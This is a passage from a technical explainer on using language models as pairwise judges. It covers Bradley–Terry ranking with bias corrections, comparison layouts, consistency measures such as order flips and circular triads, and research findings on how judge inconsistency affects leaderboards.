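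Evaluators can add columns for anything else that might sway the judge. The equation becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(θj − θi − w·x))

Here x describes how the two answers differ, for instance in length, and w is the effect of that difference on the judge. The regression estimates w and the scores together.

In the earlier example, the longer answer wins 74% of comparisons between equally strong models. If x is 1 when i's answer is longer and −1 when it is shorter, then w = ln(0.74 / 0.26) ≈ 1.05. If A wins 80% of its comparisons with B on questions where A's answer is longer, its uncorrected lead is ln(0.80 / 0.20) ≈ 1.39, or 241 Elo points. Subtracting w leaves 0.34, or 59 points. The equation predicts that A would win 58% of the time if the answers were equally long.

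The correction also depends on how the evaluator measures length. A difference of 20 tokens (the short chunks of text that language models process) is large between answers of 20 and 40 tokens but trivial between answers of 500 and 520. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang) therefore divides the difference by the combined length, which gives 0.33 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The correction also covers headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect on voters. With these corrections, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

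A column can also represent the order in which the answers appear, just as sports statisticians estimate home advantage. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking based on users' choices, corrected for loading time, length and formatting.

The regression can separate a bias from strength only if the bias varies across a model's comparisons. A model writes long answers to some questions and short answers to others, so the regression can estimate the effect of length. Family membership does not vary this way when there is only one judge. If that judge is from OpenAI, every answer by an OpenAI model carries the family label and no other answer does. Raising the family coefficient by 0.5 and lowering every OpenAI model's score by 0.5 would then leave all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Fang and colleagues note that fixed traits like this require an additional constraint.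 Remeli and Hardt fitted their family term for one judge at a time, so the verdicts alone could not have determined its size. An evaluator could solve this by using judges from several families, because the same answer would then carry the label with one judge and not with another.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

An evaluator with m models and n questions has to decide which answers the judge will see together. One of Remeli and Hardt's experiments had 12 models and 492 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multi-subject benchmark. The table shows how many comparisons four layouts would need for a set of that size.

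| Layout | Formula | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | n·m(m − 1)/2 | 492 × 66 = 32,472 |
| Anchor | n(m − 1) | 492 × 11 = 5,412 |
| Knockout tournament | n(m − 1) | 492 × 11 = 5,412 |
| Sorting | about n·m·log₂ m | 492 × 43.0 ≈ 21,166 |

Showing the judge both orders of the answers doubles all these numbers.

Comparing every pair of models, as Remeli and Hardt did here, requires the fewest assumptions because the evaluator observes every matchup directly. All models face the same opponents equally often, so Bradley–Terry scores put them in the same order as their win rates. Fitting the scores is still useful for measuring the gaps between models and correcting for bias. However, the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models. A 13th model would add 12 × 492 = 5,904 comparisons.

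**Anchor.** A 13th model adds only 492 comparisons, because the judge compares it with the anchor alone. The formula in the table is for an anchor chosen from the 12 models. An outside anchor needs n·m comparisons, or 5,904. Each model's score is the logarithm of its odds of beating the anchor. With B as the anchor in the three-model example, A scores ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85 and C scores −0.85, which predicts that A beats C 84% of the time. The judge never compares A with C to check this prediction, so the layout relies on the assumption that results against the anchor carry over to the other matchups.

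The anchor's strength also matters. Son, Oh and colleagues point out in *Arena-Lite* that comparing two answers with the anchor's answer separates them only when the anchor's falls between them in quality. If both answers beat it, or both lose to it, the evaluator can't tell which is better.

Son and colleagues run a separate knockout tournament for each question. They pair the models at random, and the winner of each pair advances to the next round. Each comparison eliminates one answer, so 12 answers require 11 comparisons. Since 12 is not a power of two, some models skip a round.

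One tournament identifies only a winner, because the second-best answer may have lost to the best one in the first round. The team therefore draws new pairs for each question and fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the results. Each model gets between one and four comparisons per question, with stronger models getting more. On average, each matchup gets 82 comparisons instead of the 492 it would get if the judge saw every pair.

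This assumes that results from different questions and rounds are interchangeable, which isn't quite true. A weak model reaches the later rounds mainly on questions that it answered unusually well, so its results in those rounds probably understate how weak it is. In *Knockout LLM Assessment*, Sandan, Dinh and Niehues (2025) use a variant in which the judge scores both answers in every round. Each answer's final score is its average over the rounds it played, so the result doesn't depend only on wins and losses.

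A list can be sorted by comparing two items at a time, and a judge can supply those comparisons. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses merge sort, which splits the list in half, sorts each half and then merges them by repeatedly comparing the best remaining item from each. Merge sort saves comparisons by inferring some of the order. Once the judge has preferred A to B and B to C, it places A above C without a direct comparison.

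The formula in the table shows only roughly how the number of comparisons grows. Merge sort needs at most 33 comparisons for 12 answers, or 16,236 for all 492 questions, which is half as many as comparing every pair. The reduction is much larger with more models. For 100 models, m·log₂ m is about 664 per question, while comparing every pair takes 4,950.

Sorting depends heavily on the judge's consistency, because one wrong verdict can misplace an answer relative to several others that the judge never compares it with. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a version that keeps both orders open when the judge is nearly undecided, and later chooses the one that best fits the judge's stated probabilities. This version needs more comparisons, and in the worst case their number grows with the square of the list's length. Sorting also produces a separate ranking for each question, so the evaluator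 still has to combine them, for example by averaging each model's position.

### What the scores cannot say

The evaluator has to choose the zero point of the scale. If the average is fixed at 1500, a model's score can change just because another model joins. In the three-model example, suppose model D joins, rated 400 points below C. The gaps among A, B and C stay the same, but A's score rises from 1631 to 1764. Fixing the rating of one model instead, as Artificial Analysis does, prevents this.

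Choosing a zero point cannot turn a relative score into an accuracy, because a model could lead by 131 points whether all the answers being compared are wrong or nearly all are right.

The size of a gap also depends on the judge, because random errors narrow a lead. If A's answer is better than B's on 80% of questions, a perfect judge would put A 241 points ahead. A judge that errs at random on 20% of pairs would prefer A in only 68% of them, which would reduce the lead to 131 points. Two models can therefore be much further apart on one leaderboard than on another, even if their answers are the same on both.

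## Measuring the consistency of a judge's choices

A Bradley–Terry fit produces a ranking even from verdicts that contradict one another, so evaluators measure the contradictions separately. A judge can be consistent in three ways: it can give the same verdict when given the same prompt again, choose the same answer when the two answers swap places, and give verdicts on several answers that fit a single ranking. Evaluators can check all three without golden answers.

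### The same prompt again

Suppose an evaluator sends a judge the same prompt N times and counts the verdicts for A, for B and for a tie. Repeat agreement is the share that went to the most common verdict:

repeat agreement = max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N

If the judge chooses A in 43 of 50 runs and B in the other 7, its repeat agreement is 0.86. Some studies instead report how often two runs agree. That figure is lower, about 0.86² + 0.14² = 0.76 in this example.

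*The Coin Flip Judge?* had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict, but a few questions accounted for most of this. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight questions, while on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the majority. These figures probably overstate how inconsistent the judges were, because the study deliberately paired answers of similar quality. It also shuffled their order between runs, so some of the disagreement is order bias.

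Repeat agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, but it gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of cases. Requiring three matching runs is strict, since a judge that gave its usual verdict 85% of the time, and the opposite one otherwise, would give three matching verdicts on only 62% of cases.

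However, a low temperature doesn't remove order bias. The two judges that Norman and colleagues found highly repeatable but severely order-biased both ran at temperature 0.

### The answers in the other order

The second level requires two verdicts on each pair, one in each order:

order-flip rate = pairs on which the verdict changes with the order / all pairs

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this rate Intra-Pair Instability in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, which introduced SAGE, a test of judges that uses no human labels. Their version also counts a pair if the judge picks a winner in one order and declares a tie in the other.

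Both chance and order bias can cause flips. Li (2025), in *Estimating the Error of Large Language Models at Pairwise Text Comparison*, works out how many to expect from chance alone. Suppose a judge picks the worse answer with probability ε, whichever answer comes first. Its two verdicts conflict if it errs in exactly one of the two orders, which happens with probability

2ε(1 − ε)

An error rate of 10% therefore produces flips on 18% of pairs, and an error rate of 30% produces them on 42%. The highest possible flip rate is 50%, for a judge that chooses at random. If ties are allowed and the judge picks one of the three verdicts at random, it will be inconsistent on two-thirds of pairs. Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B was inconsistent on 76.2% of a sample of 1,120 pairs. That is more than random choice can explain, so the order of the answers must have decided many of its verdicts.

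The formula can't safely be used to estimate accuracy from flips, because a judge that is wrong 90% of the time flips on 18% of pairs, the same as a judge that is right 90% of the time.

In a separate test, Feng and colleagues compared each of 800 pairs 20 times. They concluded that a new verdict would match the most common verdict on its pair at least 97% of the time. Random variation of that size would make the verdicts from the two answer orders disagree on at most 6% of pairs. On SAGE's harder questions, all thirteen judges were inconsistent on at least 25% of pairs. If those judges were about as repeatable, the order of the answers caused most of their inconsistency.

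Flips are most common on *close pairs*, whose two answers differ little in quality. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested JEV, a judging system that outputs a probability for each choice, on 27,367 pairs of political statements in both orders. When JEV gave its choice a probability below 0.5, which is possible because it could also choose a tie, it flipped on 36.6% of pairs. It flipped on 1.4% when the probability was between 0.70 and 0.85, and never when it was above 0.95.

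*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) measured the same effect using 200 school texts that teachers had already ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4 mini chose the same text in both orders on 66% of the quarter of pairs closest in the teachers' ranking, and on 96% of the quarter furthest apart. An overall flip rate therefore depends on which pairs are chosen as well as on the judge. The texts also affected the direction of the bias. When GPT-5.4 mini flipped, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% of the time on a set of student essays.

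### Whether the verdicts fit one ranking

A judge can choose the same answer from every pair, whichever order the two are shown in, and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These verdicts form a *circular triad*, and no ranking fits all three. In 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith proposed counting circular triads to measure how reliable a judge is. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to language models.

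The evaluator needs one verdict on every pair, with no ties, but only has to know how many comparisons each answer won. In any triad that isn't circular, exactly one answer beats both of the others. An answer with s wins does this in s(s − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of answers it has beaten. Subtracting these from the total leaves the circular triads. For n answers,

circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of s(s − 1)/2 over all answers

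The largest possible number is n(n² − 4)/24 if n is even and n(n² − 1)/24 if n is odd. Kendall's coefficient of consistency compares the two:

coefficient = 1 − circular triads / largest possible number

Suppose six answers win 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 of their comparisons. In 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 16 of the 20 triads, one answer beats the other two, so the remaining 4 are circular. With six answers, at most 6 × 32 / 24 = 8 triads can be circular, so the coefficient is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

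This result is worse than it looks. The three verdicts in a triad have eight possible combinations, two of which are circular, so a judge choosing at random would average 5 circular triads out of 20, for a coefficient of 0.375. It would produce four or fewer about 40% of the time. Evaluators can't distinguish a fairly good judge from a random one using one question with six answers, so they have to combine results from many questions.

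A single reversed verdict can also produce these win counts. Suppose a judge's verdicts fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E, F, except that it prefers F to A. A and F then form a circular triad with each of the four answers between them. If the judge had instead reversed only A and B, there would be no circular triads, because its verdicts would fit the ranking B, A, C, D, E, F. A reversal therefore lowers the coefficient more when the two answers are further apart in the ranking.

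With many answers, at most about a quarter of all triads can be circular, so the coefficient is close to 1 minus four times the share that are. *JEV versus LLMs* gives an example with 80 responses, in which 639 of the 82,160 triads (0.78%) were circular and the coefficient was 0.970.

Comparing every pair is expensive, but Pokharel and colleagues show that a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate the coefficient. If the judge compares 40% of the pairs, about 0.4³ = 6.4% of the triads will have all three pairs compared, and the share of those that are circular is an unbiased estimate of the share overall. An anchor layout doesn't allow this, because it never compares three answers with one another. Counting circular triads can also miss inconsistencies that span more than three answers. In the simulations of *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026), a test based on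 circular triads had limited power to detect that verdicts didn't fit a single scale, because it uses only three items at a time.

Verdicts that fit one ranking aren't necessarily repeatable. Pokharel and colleagues describe a method that draws a random ranking in each run and reports only verdicts that fit it, so it never produces a circular triad even though its ranking keeps changing. They found a milder version of this problem when three small models compared people in need of housing or emergency care. Llama 3 8B had the highest coefficient on all four datasets. Qwen2.5 7B had the lowest on three, yet its rankings changed the least between runs. Each run used a different random 40% of the pairs, so those changes reflect missing comparisons as well as changed verdicts.

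### How ties create violations

The coefficient assumes that every comparison has a winner. Without ties, at most two of the four triads among four answers can be circular. With ties, all four can be inconsistent, as *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties* (2017) shows, so Kendall's maximum no longer applies. Ties make two more kinds of violation possible:

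- A beats B and B beats C, but A and C tie.
- A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C.

A sensible judge can produce the second kind. Suppose three summaries contain 10, 9 and 8 of an article's main facts, and the judge can detect only differences of two facts or more. It declares a tie between the first and second summaries and between the second and third, but prefers the first to the third. It would give the same verdicts every time, regardless of the order in which each pair was shown.

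Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, count both of these violations along with circular triads. Their non-transitivity ratio is the share of all sets of k answers that contain at least one violation:

non-transitivity ratio = sets of k answers with a violation / all sets of k answers

They report the ratio for sets of four and five answers. It rises with the size of the set even if the judge is no worse, because four answers contain 4 triads and five contain 10. If 2% of triads had a violation, independently of one another, the ratio would be about 8% for sets of four and 18% for sets of five.

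The questions came from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, and the judges date from 2023 and 2024. In the standard procedure, the judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers recorded any disagreement between the two results as a tie. The table shows the percentage of sets with a violation under this procedure and under TrustJudge, the researchers' alternative.

| Judge | Four answers, standard | Four answers, TrustJudge | Five answers, standard | Five answers, TrustJudge |
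|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.4 | 8.1 | 54.7 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3 | 3.8 | 37.0 | 8.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2 | 1.9 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 11.7 | 2.8 | 24.3 | 6.0 |

TrustJudge replaces the recorded ties with a calculation similar to Chen and colleagues' averaging. For each verdict, including a tie, it adds the probabilities that the judge gives in the two answer orders, then picks the verdict with the highest total.

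Most of the original violations involved ties, so any method that removes ties will remove many violations, even if it picks the wrong winners. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the verdicts with labels that people had checked. With TrustJudge, agreement rose from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o and from 72.1% to 78.9% for Llama 3.2 3B. This is only weak evidence that TrustJudge breaks ties well. A tie counted as an error whenever one answer was labelled the winner, so breaking ties at random would also have raised agreement.

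Later results confirm that circular triads are rare. For each of the six judges that Brocai and Becker tested, purely circular triads made up 0.0% of triads on both sets of texts, while triads with two ties and one winner made up between 3.6% and 29.3%. The total share of violations closely followed each judge's rate of order flips, with a correlation of 0.93, because a flip counts as a tie. Zarei and colleagues tested 800 sets of three summaries. When GPT-5-mini was given the article first, it picked a clear winner in all three comparisons for only 315 sets, and one of those (0.32%) was circular.

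TrustJudge also changes how a judge scores answers one at a time. Wang and colleagues count a conflict when the scores and the direct comparison disagree, such as when the lower-scored answer wins or when one of two answers with equal scores wins. With TrustJudge, the judge scores on a 100-point scale instead of a five-point one, and the final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. On a five-point scale, a judge that gives a probability of 0.62 to a score of 3 and 0.38 to a 4 would normally award a 3, but the weighted average is 3.38. These changes reduced conflicts from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs for Llama 3.1 70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o. Part of the reduction probably comes from fewer equal scores.

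### SAGE

Feng and colleagues published SAGE in December 2025. Its 650 questions come from RewardBench 2, a test of judges with known correct choices, and WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each question has an easy and a hard set of six answers. Six models of very different ability, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Llama 3.2 1B, wrote the easy set. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the whole hard set, so most of its pairs are close in quality. For each set, the judge compares all 15 pairs in both orders, which makes 30 verdicts.

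SAGE's first measure is the order-flip rate. The second is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change for a single ranking, with ties allowed, to fit them all. In the earlier example, where F beats A but every other verdict fits the ranking, two verdicts would have to change, one for each order in which the pair is shown. The table shows both measures for eight of the thirteen judges and for people.

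| Judge | Released | Flip rate, easy | Flip rate, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 8.7% | 26.9% | 1.33 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3 235B | July 2025 | 9.8% | 33.1% | 1.49 | 5.18 |
| GPT-5-Chat | August 2025 | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 16.0% | 46.0% | 2.49 | 7.76 |
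| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 16.4% | 50.2% | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 22.1% | 57.3% | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 27.9% | 46.4% | 4.43 | 7.69 |
| People | – | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Feng and colleagues write in their abstract that even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. That matches their detailed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but those results give 43.6% for GPT-5-Chat, the version of GPT-5 they tested.

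The second measure adds little to the first. If a judge's two verdicts on a pair conflict, at least one must change to fit any ranking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard set, order flips therefore account for at least 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 of the 4.08 changes per question, and contradictions between different pairs account for at most the other 0.33.

Consistency also varied by subject. On the hard set, DeepSeek-V3.1 was inconsistent on 21.4% of pairs in mathematics but on 58.5% in following precise instructions. Llama 3.1 8B did worst on mathematics, at 65.3%. A likely reason is that a judge can easily tell a right solution from a wrong one only if it can solve the problem itself.

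Feng and colleagues suspected that judges applied different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. They had judges write one rubric per question and use it for all 15 pairs. This led to relative reductions of 16.1% in the flip rate and 11.0% in the number of verdicts that would need to change. The result fits their explanation, but a rubric might also help by making the judge look at details.

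Combining the verdicts of three judges helped less on hard questions. A panel of weaker models had a flip rate of 11.6% on the easy set, compared with 13.3% for its best member, but on the hard set the rates were 40.0% and 41.5%. A panel of stronger models had a flip rate of 24.5% on the hard set, compared with 25.0% for its best member. Having several copies of one model debate before choosing usually made the choices less consistent. For Qwen3 4B, debate raised the flip rate on the easy set from 12.9% to 33.4%.

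**Comparison with labelled tests.** Across the thirteen judges, the flip rate on the easy set had a Spearman correlation of 0.80 with the error rate on LLMBar's misleading pairs and 0.89 with the error rate on RewardBench 2. The second measure gave nearly the same figures, 0.79 and 0.88. Some connection is expected, because verdicts that contradict one another can't all be correct. But contradictions set only a minimum on the number of errors, since a judge with a consistent bias can be wrong without contradicting itself. The judges also ranged from a model with 4 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost anything that improves with general ability would correlate with accuracy across such a range. These correlations don't show whether a judge's inconsistency damages its ranking of other models.

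**Comparison with people.** Twenty graduate students judged the answers to 50 questions, taking an average of 7.3 minutes per pair on the easy set and 10.4 on the hard set. On the hard set, their verdicts differed between the two answer orders for 33.2% of pairs, about the same rate as for Qwen3 235B. Feng and colleagues conclude that human judgments are too unstable to serve as a gold standard.

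However, the comparison is unfair to the students, because the researchers gave the two orders of each pair to different people to stop them from remembering their earlier choices. The 33.2% includes ordinary differences of opinion, while each model was compared only with itself. The second measure also reflects these differences. Although people and Qwen3 235B had almost the same flip rate, fitting a ranking required changing 6.52 human verdicts per question but only 5.18 of the model's. Verdicts from people with different tastes are less likely to fit one ranking, even if each person is consistent.

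### Newer judges

Judges released in 2026 flip much less often in some tests. In spring 2026, Norman and colleagues measured flip rates for 16 judges on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, flipped 12.7% of the time on MT-Bench and 38.0% on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February 2026, flipped less often on JudgeBench, the harder test (2.0% and 2.2%), than on MT-Bench (3.5% and 3.8%). SAGE's mathematics questions show the same pattern. A judge that can work out the correct answer can easily choose between the two, however hard the problem is for other models.

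These rates aren't directly comparable with SAGE's, because the answers in SAGE's hard set all came from one model and often didn't differ objectively in correctness. Norman and colleagues also switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so those models may judge differently in normal use.

A comparison on the same task also shows progress. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) had two Google models compare Chinese translations in both orders. The disagreement score was 51.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.6 for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also declared far fewer ties. Small models have improved less. In Brocai and Becker's tests, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, the small versions of a March 2026 model, still changed their verdicts on 20% to 27% of pairs.

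## What inconsistency does to the ranking and how it is repaired

A judge that contradicts itself can still rank models well, because a ranking averages thousands of verdicts. Even so, some researchers treat inconsistency as a defect that makes rankings unreliable, while others regard most of it as expected noise on close pairs that has little effect on the ranking.

### Rankings that depend on the anchor

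Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that inconsistency is a defect. They took 20 models from AlpacaEval, which usually uses GPT-4 Turbo as its anchor, and had a judge compare every pair of models. For each pair of answers, they averaged the judge's probabilities over both orders.

Xu and colleagues then picked groups of three models and counted the questions on which the judge's three preferences formed a circle. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% of questions when the three models clearly differed in strength and on 8.5% when all three were similar. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% of questions in every group, close to the 25% expected from a judge choosing at random. On more than 96% of questions, the order of the answers changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference in at least one of the three comparisons. In the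 published version of the study, they also report similar trends with other judges and datasets.

Most of these contradictions cancelled out across questions. When the researchers averaged GPT-4 Turbo's preferences over all questions, they found no circular triads among the 20 models, although 20 models form 1,140 triads. The choice of anchor still affected the ranking, because an anchor layout depends on how large each win rate is and not only on who wins. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates p among three models must satisfy

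ln(p_AC / (1 − p_AC)) = ln(p_AB / (1 − p_AB)) + ln(p_BC / (1 − p_BC))

GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o, so the two should have had the same win rate against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o had 0.68 and GPT-4 Turbo had 0.72. GPT-4 Turbo therefore ranks above GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the anchor, but below it, by 0.67 to 0.68, when Llama 3 70B is the anchor.

Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, two rankings gave the same rank to 61% of the models.

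The rank changes behind these figures may be small. If about eight of 20 models change rank between two rankings, four swaps of neighbours could account for all the changes. Those swaps would reverse the order of 4 of the 190 pairs of models, a Kendall distance of only 0.02. Some models may have moved further, but the judge couldn't separate GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o even when it compared them directly. Sampling error also contributes. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so a win rate has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, more than the one-point lead that GPT-4o had with Llama 3 70B as the anchor.

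As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry scores. Each model then has 19 opponents, so one unusual matchup matters less. The table compares these rankings with the human votes on Chatbot Arena. The numbers of pairs in the table are calculated from Kendall's tau.

| Ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| One anchor | 0.632 | 35 |
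| Every pair | 0.684 | 30 |
| One anchor, corrected for length | 0.821 | 17 |
| Every pair, corrected for length | 0.863 | 13 |

Comparing every pair therefore corrected the order of four or five pairs. It also took ten times as many matchups, so part of the gain may come from having more data. Xu and colleagues reduce the number of matchups with SWIM, a version that places a new model by matching it with opponents close to its current score. On a leaderboard of 20 models, a new model needs about five matchups instead of 20, and agreement with Chatbot Arena was almost the same.

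Changing the prompt helped less. Adding a checklist of criteria reduced the contradictions slightly, while allowing ties increased them. Asking for written reasoning first made GPT-4 Turbo less sensitive to the order of the answers but more likely to prefer answers in a circle. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) also found more circular preferences when Gemma 2 9B reasoned first. The share of five-summary sets without circles was 94.8% when the model compared summaries directly and 74.0% when it reasoned first. They suggest that the model applies different standards to different pairs when it reasons.

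### Why close pairs cost little

Brocai and Becker argue that the usual measures of consistency mislead evaluators because they count every pair equally. Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A is stronger than answer B by Δ, the odds that A wins are exp(Δ) to 1, so

ln P(A beats B) − ln P(B beats A) = Δ

If a judge flips its verdict from A to B, the log-likelihood falls by Δ. When Δ is 0.1, A should win 52% of the time, so a verdict for B is almost as likely as one for A. When Δ is 3, A should win 95% of the time, so a verdict for B is strong evidence that the judge made a mistake.

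This shows how surprising a flip is, but not how much it changes the ranking. If the judge compares every pair equally often, the ranking follows total wins, so a reversed verdict moves one win from one answer to another, however far apart the two are. Distance does affect how errors add up. Brocai and Becker point out that errors on close pairs average out, while errors on pairs that are far apart tend to push an answer's score in one direction.

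Suppose ten texts have a true order from 1 (best) to 10, and a judge compares all 45 pairs once. With no errors, text 1 wins nine comparisons, text 2 wins eight, and so on down to zero for text 10. If the judge gets all nine pairs of neighbours wrong, most totals stay the same. Text 5, for example, loses to text 6 but beats text 4, so it still has five wins. Only texts 1 and 10 change totals. Text 1 drops to eight wins and ties with text 2, while text 10 rises to one and ties with text 9, so ranking by wins produces two ties but puts no pair in the wrong order.

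Suppose instead that the judge makes nine errors on pairs that are far apart in the correct order, by preferring each of the bottom three texts to each of the top three. Texts 1, 2 and 3 fall to 6, 5 and 4 wins, and texts 8, 9 and 10 rise to 5, 4 and 3. All ten texts now have between three and six wins. In the resulting ranking, seven pairs are in the wrong order and eight are tied. The judge was right on 80% of pairs in both cases.

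Brocai and Becker ran a larger simulation of the same kind. They drew the strengths of the texts from a normal distribution and generated human verdicts with the Bradley–Terry model. All their simulated judges agreed with exactly 60% of the human verdicts, but some spread their disagreements evenly while others concentrated them on pairs of texts far apart in strength. The more the disagreements fell on these pairs, the worse the ranking became. The judges' rankings differed less in quality when Brocai and Becker raised the agreement rate or had the judges choose at random on pairs close in strength instead of actively disagreeing.

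They then tested six small judges on the 200 school texts that teachers had ranked and on 200 student essays with human marks. The table shows the results for the school texts. The middle columns give the share of pairs on which each judge chose the same text in both orders, and the last column gives the Spearman correlation between the judge's ranking and the teachers'.

| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Correlation with teachers |
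|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.755 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.788 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma 3 4B flipped on 78% of pairs and still ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano, which flipped on 22%. Gemma 3 12B produced the best ranking despite being the second least consistent judge overall.

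Across the six judges and two sets of texts, consistency on far pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.897 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.245 for consistency on close pairs and 0.559 for all pairs. Only the correlation for far pairs was statistically significant.

With just 12 data points, these correlations are imprecise. Even if the points were independent, the data would be compatible with a true correlation of anywhere from about 0 to 0.86 for all pairs, and from about 0.65 to 0.97 for far pairs. The points aren't fully independent, because each judge appears twice. The texts all came from education, and the study left out larger judges because they rank these texts too well to show much difference. Brocai and Becker also identified the far pairs using human rankings, which an evaluator without golden answers usually doesn't have.

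Still, Xu and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. They also found most contradictions among similar models, and their example of a changed ranking involved two models with a win rate of 0.50 against each other. Inconsistency on close pairs does little harm if an evaluator wants to separate strong models from weak ones. It matters more at the top of a leaderboard, where models are often nearly equal. Brocai and Becker accept that close pairs will matter more as judges improve.

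### Contradictions within a run and changes between runs

In the tests by Pokharel and colleagues, Llama 3 8B's choices were more consistent within a run than Qwen2.5 7B's, but its rankings changed more between runs. In comparisons of 698 families in need of housing, about 3.3% of Llama's triads were circular, compared with 5.2% of Qwen's. Two runs with Llama put 6.0% of pairs of families in opposite order, compared with 3.5% for Qwen.

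Extra comparisons make the ranking more stable without making the judge any less contradictory. Pokharel and colleagues simulated verdicts on 30 items with a Bradley–Terry model and kept different shares of the pairs. The estimated coefficient of consistency stayed at about 0.86, whether they kept 20% of the pairs or all of them. Kendall's tau between two rankings from separate samples was about 0.55 with 20% of the pairs and rose steadily as they kept more.

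They suggest starting with a small set of items, such as 30, and comparing all 435 pairs. If the coefficient is high but the ranking changes between runs, the evaluator needs more comparisons. If the coefficient is low, more data can't stop the judge from contradicting itself, but it can average out the contradictions. In their own simulations, larger sets of items gave more stable rankings at the same coefficient, so their claim that more data won't help in this case goes too far.

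One finding by Pokharel and colleagues seems to challenge Brocai and Becker. In a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced items, circular triads occur almost only among near neighbours. The number of circular triads therefore grows in proportion to the length of the list, while the total number of triads grows with the cube of the length, so the circular share falls towards zero. In the real data, this share stayed roughly constant as the number of families or patients increased. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that the judges' errors don't depend on the distance between items in the way the model assumes.

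However, they drew the smaller sets at random from the full set. A random triad from a random subset is also a random triad from the full set, so the expected share of circular triads is the same at every size, whatever causes them. In the evenly spaced model, by contrast, each new item extends the range from best to worst, which adds many far pairs. The constant share therefore doesn't show that the judges were inconsistent on far pairs.

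Apart from their effect on the ranking's overall accuracy, contradictions can also matter when there is a cutoff. If a city has housing for 100 families, the family ranked 100 gets a home and the next one doesn't. Those two families are a close pair, and Pokharel and colleagues object that which one gets the home may depend on how the ranking method happens to resolve the judge's contradictions. A few swapped neighbours matter much less on a leaderboard.

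### Merging judges and removing cycles

Several methods try to repair the verdicts themselves. Hu, Zhang and colleagues introduced PGED in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*. It combines several judges and then removes their contradictions. PGED draws an arrow from one answer to another if any judge preferred the first, and weights the arrow by the number of votes. It then looks for the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal leaves no cycles, meaning that no path of arrows leads back to its start.

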